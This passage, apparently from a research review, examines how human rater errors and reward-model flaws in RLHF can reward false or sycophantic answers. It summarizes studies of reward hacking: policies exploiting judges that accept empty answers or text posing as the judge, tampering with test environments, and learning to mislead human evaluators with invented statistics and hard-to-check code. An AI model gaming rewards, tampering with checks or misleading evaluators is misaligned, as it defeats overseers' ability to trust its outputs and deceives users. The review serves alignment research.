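People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests this is partly because raters often have no real preference about greetings and routine factual content and choose only because the task requires an answer. Such choices add noise to the data but don't favor false responses.

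Researchers have also tried to count the wrong labels in HH-RLHF, with very different results:

- In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen test labels to be wrong.
- *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the labels and found that it disagreed with 25% of them.
- *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated that 39% were wrong, compared with under 4% in the original HelpSteer dataset.

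These figures depend heavily on the method of checking. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick repeated Gemini's audit, the three models agreed on only 48% of pairs. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, but all three models confirmed only 38. At least some of the disputed labels were probably real mistakes, since a model trained after *RLTHF* reversed the 25% did better than one trained on the original labels. But a rater who chose the wrong label may have misjudged tone or relevance rather than preferred a false answer.

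### How often a falsehood wins

To measure how often raters prefer a false answer, researchers need pairs in which they know which response is more accurate. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two long factual responses to each prompt, then added errors to one. Three non-expert raters declared a tie in 18% of comparisons. In the rest, they picked the response without added errors 77% of the time, so they preferred the one with added errors in about 19% of all comparisons. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because the other response could contain the model's own mistakes.

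Raters can also choose a false response because it flatters them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write a convincing response agreeing with each one and another correcting it. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers may not have held the misconceptions themselves, so they had no particular reason to feel flattered by a response that agreed with one.

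The same researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 to label 23 features of the responses. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response a rater preferred. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for *inappropriate agreement*, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting. An AI grader assessed both responses in each comparison. The last column below counts only comparisons in which exactly one response agreed inappropriately.

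| Dataset | Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately | Only the other response did | Share of these cases won by inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

By this measure, raters did no better than chance at rejecting responses that inappropriately agreed with the user, and slightly worse in two of the datasets. They were better at rejecting responses that wrongly challenged a valid claim. When only one response did this, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the other 74% of the time. A policy trained on these votes would be penalized more for wrongly correcting a user than for wrongly agreeing.

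The grader's errors make the table less certain. The grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 examples, but agreed with two other AI graders on only 71% and 78% of responses. Random grading errors pull the last column towards 50%, so raters' true preference may be stronger than the table shows.

The averages also combine very different results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to disagreement, the difference was −3.5 points, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

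### How many comparisons reward a falsehood

In Chatbot Arena, at least 26% of examples contained a user claim, and inappropriate agreement won in 10.9% of those comparisons. Inappropriate agreement therefore won in roughly 2.8% of the whole dataset, and the better response won instead in 2.2%. The same calculation gives estimates of 3.2% and 2.3% for HH-RLHF, and 1.4% for both in Community Alignment.

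This covers only responses to users' claims. A broader estimate, which includes false answers to plain questions, needs three quantities:

share of comparisons that reward a falsehood = f · m · e

where f is the share of prompts with a fact at issue, m is the share of those in which one response is true and the other false, and e is how often raters prefer the false one. If the model is right with probability p each time, and its two attempts are independent, m = 2p(1 − p).

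| Estimate | Fact at issue (f) | Model is right (p) | One true, one false (m) | Rater prefers the false one (e) | Comparisons that reward a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 90% | 18% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 35% | 80% | 32% | 23% | 2.6% |
| High | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The values of f come from InstructGPT's questions and classification tasks, the programming and science in HelpSteer3, and the ChatGPT messages that seek information or advice. The middle error rate comes from Findeis and colleagues, and the high one is how often judges believed dishonest human consultants. The low error rate and all three values of p are guesses.

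The estimate varies about thirtyfold, and even the high figure may be too low for long answers. Two essays are rarely equally accurate, so m could approach 100%, which would raise the middle estimate to 8%. In assigned consultancy with human experts, judges accepted a falsehood in about 20% of sessions.

On the middle estimate, another 8.6% of comparisons reward the truth over a falsehood, more than three times as many as reward the falsehood. This is the strongest numerical support for the comforting inference, but it is an average, and the effects of training can vary by type of prompt.

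### Whether ordinary prompts dilute the bad ones

Someone reassured by these numbers can argue that a few bad comparisons will have little influence among thousands of ordinary ones. If the reward model learns one general rule about truth, it should be that raters usually prefer the true answer.

A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives this view some support. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy. For social harmony, they instructed the judge to reward responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps with instructions like these, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately only about three percentage points more often than with instructions emphasizing the opposite values. A weak preference scattered through human ratings might have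 a smaller effect, though longer training or a more capable model might increase it.

The argument against dilution follows from the way developers fit a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if raters prefer the false response with probability e on some recognizable group of prompts, the best-fitting lead for the true response is

ln( (1 − e) / e )

The truth earns 1.2 points more reward than the falsehood when e is 23%, but 0.3 points less when e is 58%, the rate at which inappropriate agreement won in HH-RLHF. The formula doesn't include the size of the group of prompts. A small group gives the reward model fewer examples to learn from, but ordinary prompts don't cancel out what it learns there unless it fails to tell the two kinds apart. The ideal policy is also calculated separately for each prompt, so good behavior on other prompts doesn't offset a reward for falsehood.

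If the reward model can't distinguish the groups, ordinary prompts may strengthen its tendency to reward agreement instead of diluting it. Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena also favored more agreeable responses by 14 to 15 percentage points when users made valid factual claims. Agreement is often appropriate in those cases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could learn a broader association between agreement and reward.

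Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested dilution more directly by training models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so rarity alone is not a safeguard. However, these models learned from the approval of the users themselves, and a reward model trained on outside raters may not respond to the same vulnerabilities.

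In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, where it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher than average share of thumbs-up.

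Between late 2024 and late 2025, such cases also became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers could not establish why, and changes in who gave feedback or what they discussed may explain part of the increase. The trend therefore doesn't show that training on feedback caused the behavior.

The formula suggests that bad comparisons can become rarer even as raters get worse at spotting a model's mistakes. This problem is subtler than the one expected by people who distrust dilution, who also think bad comparisons will become more common as models surpass their raters. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, but its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so raters prefer the false response 50% of the time instead of 23%. The share of factual comparisons with one true and one false response falls from 32% to 9.5%, and the share that reward a falsehood falls from 7.4%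 to 4.8%.

Raters used to choose the true answer in more than three quarters of the mixed comparisons and now choose it in only half, so their labels no longer train the model to favor true answers. A developer who counted bad labels would still see an improvement.

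## The reward model as the judge that training exploits

A consultant has to persuade a person, while a policy in RLHF has to score well with a reward model. The raters never see most of what the policy writes, so a bad answer can score well either because the raters would have liked it or because the reward model is wrong about what they would like.

### Two errors between quality and reward

Since only differences in reward matter, take two responses to one prompt. Let q be the first response's true lead in quality, h the lead that raters' choices imply under the Bradley–Terry formula, and r the lead that the reward model gives it, all on the same scale. Then

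r − q = (h − q) + (r − h)

The first bracket is the raters' error, and the second is the reward model's error in imitating them.

Suppose a tenant asks how soon a landlord must return a deposit, and the legal deadline is 14 days. One answer gives only "14 days". Another gives 30 days, cites a section of the housing code and explains the rule clearly. Raters with no legal training prefer the second answer. The reward model also scores it highly, because it has learned to favor citations from raters who like them.

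Another answer never mentions the deposit and consists of a dozen headings, each followed by "Great question! I hope this helps." Any rater would reject it. But headings and friendly phrases were more common in the responses that raters preferred, and the reward model has never scored a response that contained nothing else. A developer who reads a few samples will notice this answer, but probably not the one about 30 days.

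Consultancy has only the kind of error that raters make, because the judge's verdict is the score. Even if no consultant could fool a judge, a policy might still exploit errors in a reward model fitted to that judge's choices.

### Why a learned judge is easier to exploit than a person

A consultant gets a few rounds with a judge, while a policy can keep trying responses on its reward model for as long as the developers pay for the computation. In a small experiment reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Each of their main runs had 300 steps of 256 responses, or 76,800 responses, which would take a person 1,280 hours to judge at a minute each.

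A person would also learn from seeing the same trick repeatedly. The judges in these runs were supposed to compare each answer with the correct one, but some accepted an answer that was only an opening brace, "{", or the words "Thought process:". By the time such a trick took hold, it had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. A rater who had read the same empty answer 200 times would surely have stopped accepting it, but a fixed reward model keeps giving it the same score. The Gemini judge likewise kept approving solutions containing text that posed as the judge, even when nearly all of them contained it.

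Training also leads the policy towards outputs on which the reward model is least reliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to distribution shift, since developers fit the reward model to the starting model's outputs and the policy then moves away from them. As a result, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, the policy apologized persistently, and training collapsed.

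### What a learned judge may do better

A reward model pools the choices of many raters, which removes a lot of noise. If each rater picks the more accurate response 77% of the time and their errors are independent, a reward model trained on enough comparisons can learn to score the more accurate response higher every time. But pooling also makes shared mistakes more consistent. When HH-RLHF raters compared a response that wrongly agreed with the user to one that did not, they chose the better one 42% of the time. A reward model that had learned the majority's preference perfectly would never score the better one higher.

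A reward model may also have learned the answer from its training text, as Roger pointed out in *Open consultancy*. Results from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) fit this idea. The benchmark tested whether reward models could pick the one accurate response out of four. The best model in the ranking succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the researchers labeled responses as accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed, so the test leaves out errors that language models tend to miss.

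In the deposit example, a reward model that had learned the housing code might score "14 days" higher even though the raters had not preferred it. Its failure to imitate the raters would then cancel out their mistake.

### How reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the imitation error in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting responses to add more of one feature while changing as little else as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. The tested models' preferences conflicted with those of the majority of three people in 39.4% of comparisons. For reward models, the figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and about 15% for lists. Because the researchers designed the pairs to expose these weaknesses, the error rate on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

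The reward models seem to have magnified small imbalances in their training data. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the added features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices. For a reward model, the correlation was +0.36. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise, and the reward model learned to favor the jargon itself.

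With flattery, by contrast, reward models chose agreeable responses about as often as people did. General-purpose language models acting as evaluators chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data contain only localized pressure to agree, so replacing raters with an AI judge may add a bias that the raters mostly lack.

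### The over-optimization law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy trains harder against an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They fit smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

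They measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R_best-of-n(d) = d · (α − β·d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the effect that later reverses it. Each method has its own values of α and β, which also depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

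With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Responses drawn (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten draws bring most of the benefit. At 60,000 draws the gold score is a third below its peak, and it would return to zero at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

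The decline needs an explanation, because random error alone would not produce it. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is

gain in reward × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in reward is real, so more optimization helps less than the reward suggests but never does harm. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to outputs unlike those the reward model was fitted on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

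Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model didn't solve the problem. At any given distance from that model, a policy trained with the penalty got no higher a gold score than one trained without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result may depend on their training settings. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and said the law might not hold for models that could.

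Their setup leaves out the raters' error because it treats the gold model's preferences as the truth. Consultancy leaves out the imitation error instead, so neither experiment shows how the two errors combine. The gold model was also a doubtful standard in places. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge" as the best of ten sampled answers. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, which the gold model scored below average. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge.

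Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain. In their model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min( ln M, KL )

Extra comparisons add little when KL is below ln M. Once KL exceeds ln M, further optimization adds little and risks harm. More data helps slowly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.8 to 3.6. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern closely, and it held a little more loosely when random noise had changed 34% of the labels. Random noise differs from mistakes that raters share, however, and the researchers left tests with human preferences for future work.

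### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse model

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on fixed sets of responses. Malik and colleagues found that these scores predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse policy if the two were built from different model families. The top model in their 2025 ranking averaged 84.1% across six areas but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

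In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model, fitted to Reddit votes on stories, as the gold standard for creative writing. Smaller judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with it more often than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. In one comparison, the policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by a judge that answered at once reached 961.

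This appears to contradict the experiments in which reasoning made judges harder to exploit. The results may differ because a judge can use reasoning to check a calculation, while a story contains much less to check. The gold model also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did the same. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

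The experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest a more general reason why accuracy can mislead. A policy can learn a trick only if it tries the trick and the judge accepts it, so they calculated each trick's exposure:

rewards per step = responses per step × how often the policy tries the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the policy tries it only once in 1,000 responses. With 256 responses per step, the trick earns a reward about once every four steps. Another trick, which the judge accepts 40% of the time and the policy tries in 2% of responses, earns about two rewards per step. The policy will probably exploit the second trick first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

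Twelve of their 36 main runs led to exploitation. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all twelve, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, compared with one run in three for a judge that was 93.3% accurate. The researchers had taught the policy to try the tricks occasionally, and in control runs without this preparation no trick took hold. The result is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy finds first than of how often policies find one.

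Consultancy measures only how often the judge accepts a falsehood. Predicting what training will do also requires knowing how often the policy produces that kind of falsehood.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each response with seven others to the same problem. A trick that earns the only reward in the group is reinforced about seven times as strongly as one that is among seven rewarded responses. Successful tricks are therefore reinforced most on hard problems, where people most need help with oversight.

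Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus for a chosen feature. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its other scores stalled or fell. The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses. On one dataset, it began exploiting the bonus for favored words, which were slightly more common in good responses, at step 116. It began exploiting the bonus for self-praise, which was more common in poor responses, at step 478.

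Performance fell substantially once the policy had learned to praise itself. The starting model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark. Training without the planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Repairs and what they leave unrepaired

One remedy is to collect fresh ratings during training and refit the reward model. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and refit after each, the law by Gao and colleagues predicts an increase in the final gold score of

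β · d · ln k

This assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each additional round helps less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports, from later work, that repeated retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing gains.

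Fresh ratings also make RLHF more like consultancy. As the reward model gets better at imitating raters on the policy's newest outputs, r approaches h, and the remaining error is the raters' own. The policy then has to please people, guided by their actual reactions.

Other methods reduce the imitation error without new ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reweights the existing comparisons towards the current policy's outputs, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lets the reward model adapt to the policy's changing internal states. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. This reduced the reward model's conflicts with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the conflicts remained.

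Developers can also fit several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model then gets less reward. But models fitted to the same ratings inherit the same human mistakes, so they might all score the 30-day answer higher.

A written rubric can address both errors, because it states what a good answer must contain. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a language model decides whether the response meets each criterion:

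reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the tenant's question, a rubric might give three points for saying 14 days, two for explaining the rule and one for clarity. The bare "14 days" would get 4/6, the persuasive answer about 30 days 3/6, and the page of friendly headings close to zero. The rubric favors the correct answer only because whoever wrote it knew the law.

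Policies exploit rubrics too. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work in which policies satisfied the criteria as worded while their answers got worse overall. One remedy it describes drops some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric keeps changing during training. *RubricArmor*'s own method looks for defects in the rubric before training begins. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges lists of 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones, which are presumably harder to satisfy one phrase at a time.

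Each of these repairs also needs an independent test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a final evaluation is circular if it uses the same family of judges that supplied the reward. Small tests can also mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 examples, but it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

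### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons themselves. It relies on the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, π ∝ π_start · exp(r/β), in which β is the strength of the penalty for drift. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' choices. Raising the probability of a response is then the same as giving it a higher reward.

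Training passes the raters' error directly to the policy. If raters prefer a false response to a true one 58% of the time and β is 0.1, the best-fitting policy multiplies the odds of the false response against the true one by about 25.

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so no judge scores the policy's new outputs, and consultancy is a poor model for it. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO still over-optimizes in much the same way, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. This is probably because the comparisons cover only a tiny share of possible responses, and training can raise the probability of others that no rater has seen. The imitation error is then in the policy itself.

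In the online version, which Raychev and colleagues used for their stories, a judge compares new pairs of responses as the policy changes. This keeps the feedback up to date, but training can again exploit the judge.

### Rewards that leave nothing to argue about

When a program checks an answer against a known solution or runs tests on code, confident language earns no reward. This removes the raters' error, but a model can still pass the check without doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes models that exploit visible tests or tamper with the environment that runs them. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such opportunities 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. A single pair of models is only suggestive evidence that the training caused the difference.

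*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a cruder failure among agents in a self-improvement loop. On a set of contract-analysis tasks, runs that exploited the test setup passed all 47 cases, including one that was impossible to pass without cheating. The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and describes language-model training in its subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards". Experiments with noisy labels by Aouad and colleagues suggest that random errors may do little harm. But the judges that accepted an opening brace made the same mistake repeatedly, so the policy could learn to exploit it.

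*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lists human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics among the current sources of reward. It adds that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or answer length, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi. Laboratories can combine these sources. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group got better results with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions than with either alone. Published methods are only a rough guide to what any one laboratory does, but they suggest that people's direct comparisons now supply only part of the reward.

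Human raters' part in training may shrink further. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that AI feedback could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers, with each generation of models judging the next. Human judges in consultancy experiments would then represent raters who no longer take part in training, and experiments with language models as judges would match training more closely.

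## Whether answers that win over a reward model also win over people

RLHF trains a policy on a reward model that imitates people's choices, so the policy never interacts with those people directly. If it learns tricks that raise its reward but don't work on people, such as the page of friendly headings in the deposit example, people will reject its answers, and experiments on persuading judges will reveal little about RLHF. If the tricks also work on people, much of the comparison with consultancy still holds. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on a reward model and then show its answers to people who took no part in the training.

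### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would produce misleading answers that nobody had asked for. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by instructing them to deceive, training them on malicious examples or using rewards designed to encourage cheating. Consultancy belongs with this earlier work because its falsehoods are assigned.

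Their reading questions came from QuALITY, the dataset used in the original consultancy experiments. The policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, first learned to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the experiments by Michael and colleagues. It then chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice, much like an open consultant who takes no questions.

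The researchers trained this policy in two runs with different reward models. They fitted one reward model to people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the persuasion experiments by Khan and colleagues, so that run trained the policy to score well with an imitation of the judges in a consultancy study. They fitted the other to 38,716 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

They also trained a programming model with 7 billion parameters on problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Because the reward was a hand-made rule, the programming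 run is weaker evidence about reward models that learn from ratings.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated answers to the reading questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The program evaluators could write and run their own tests. Unlike consultancy judges, the reading evaluators could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. The researchers had dropped 10 of the 45 freelancers they first hired, including those who blindly agreed with the model, so such deference probably explains less of the result than it might elsewhere.

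### What training changed

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions of each kind from the policy before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. RLHF barely changed the correctness of the answers.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
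| Reading, reward model fitted to Khan's judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The other columns make it possible to estimate what happened across all questions. With q again as the share of correct answers, and a and b as the acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones,

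approval = q·a + (1 − q)·b

wrong verdicts = q·(1 − a) + (1 − q)·b

When q stays the same, subtracting the second line from the first isolates the change in a, and adding them isolates the change in b. About half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were correct, which gives these estimates:

| Task and source of reward | Change in acceptance of correct answers | Change in acceptance of wrong answers |
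|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +2 points | +17 points |
| Reading, reward model fitted to Khan's judges | −10 points | +22 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 0 points | +22 points |

Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. In the run based on Khan's judges, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. If half of the answers were correct, they accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones.

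The researchers checked other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the policy for answers that were actually correct. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But the reward in this run did not depend on the quality of the arguments, and many arguments on the reading task were so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure".

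### How the answers misled people

The model chose wrong answers and also made false statements. One question was about what would happen if funders redirected money to open-access journals. The trained policy backed the wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. Training had made the arguments more consistent. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

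The programs misled people by exploiting a weakness in how people check code, rather than by making false claims in words. One incorrect program from the trained policy passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and failed the evaluator's first test. The trained policy's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on testing instead of reading the code. Since the reward consisted of two simple tests, one would expect this kind of trick to work on people who also use a few simple tests.

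The results also suggest that deliberate lying may be a poor model for the errors that RLHF produces. A probe had detected bad programs almost perfectly in a model trained to write them on command, but even an improved version did little better than chance on programs from the researchers' own RLHF model. A safeguard that catches a consultant told to lie may therefore miss a policy that has merely learned to write convincing wrong answers.

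### What the reward model could not see

The study's main weakness is that its training setup made the truth very hard to learn. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, presents a critique by researchers including Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, who had planned to build on the study but found problems in its code. Micah Carroll, who advised them, had earlier shown that training on users' approval can teach models to target vulnerable people.

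During training, the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens. In about 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, with none of the story. It could not check whether an argument was true, so the policy could gain little reward except by sounding convincing.

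The study's first author told the critics that judges in the earlier persuasion experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges could rely on marks showing which quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such marks, so an invented quotation could receive as much reward as a real one.

The critics then switched to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They compared the result with the original run that used the Chatbot Arena reward model.

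| Setup | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
| Revised, with the full story | 49% | 72% |

When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Showing the full stories therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, while the new model or the new instructions seem to have removed the decline. The critics did not separate the effects of these two changes.

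The programming setup had similar but milder problems. Training cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. The critics retrained neither this model nor the one that learned from Khan's judges.

The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, meant to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deception. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a study of poor supervision. But the original paper presented the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and, as the critics point out, did not mention the missing text. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), to which Fluri contributed,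 argues more broadly that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in AI are too weak a foundation for critical safety decisions.

### What survives the criticism

The critique casts serious doubt on the idea that ordinary RLHF usually teaches models to mislead, but much less on the finding that tricks learned from a reward model can work on people. The critics reproduced the rise in reward and the fall in accuracy using the original code, but didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also didn't show people the answers of the revised policy, which was still wrong on 28% of the questions. Those errors might be easier or harder to spot than the original model's.

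The control run also complicates the claim that the policy had no way to learn the truth. Correctness rose when the reward depended on the true answer, presumably with the same shortened stories. The policy must therefore have been able to learn something about which answers were right, even if it could not have learned this from a reward model without access to the story.

The study may have been closer to assigned consultancy than its design suggests. In the critics' reproductions, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-RLHF checkpoint released by the original researchers chose B in 88.5% of cases. If the policy in the human study behaved the same way, the order of the two options would have almost entirely determined which answer it defended, much as a coin flip does in assigned consultancy. Training would then have taught it to defend whichever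 answer appeared under its preferred letter.

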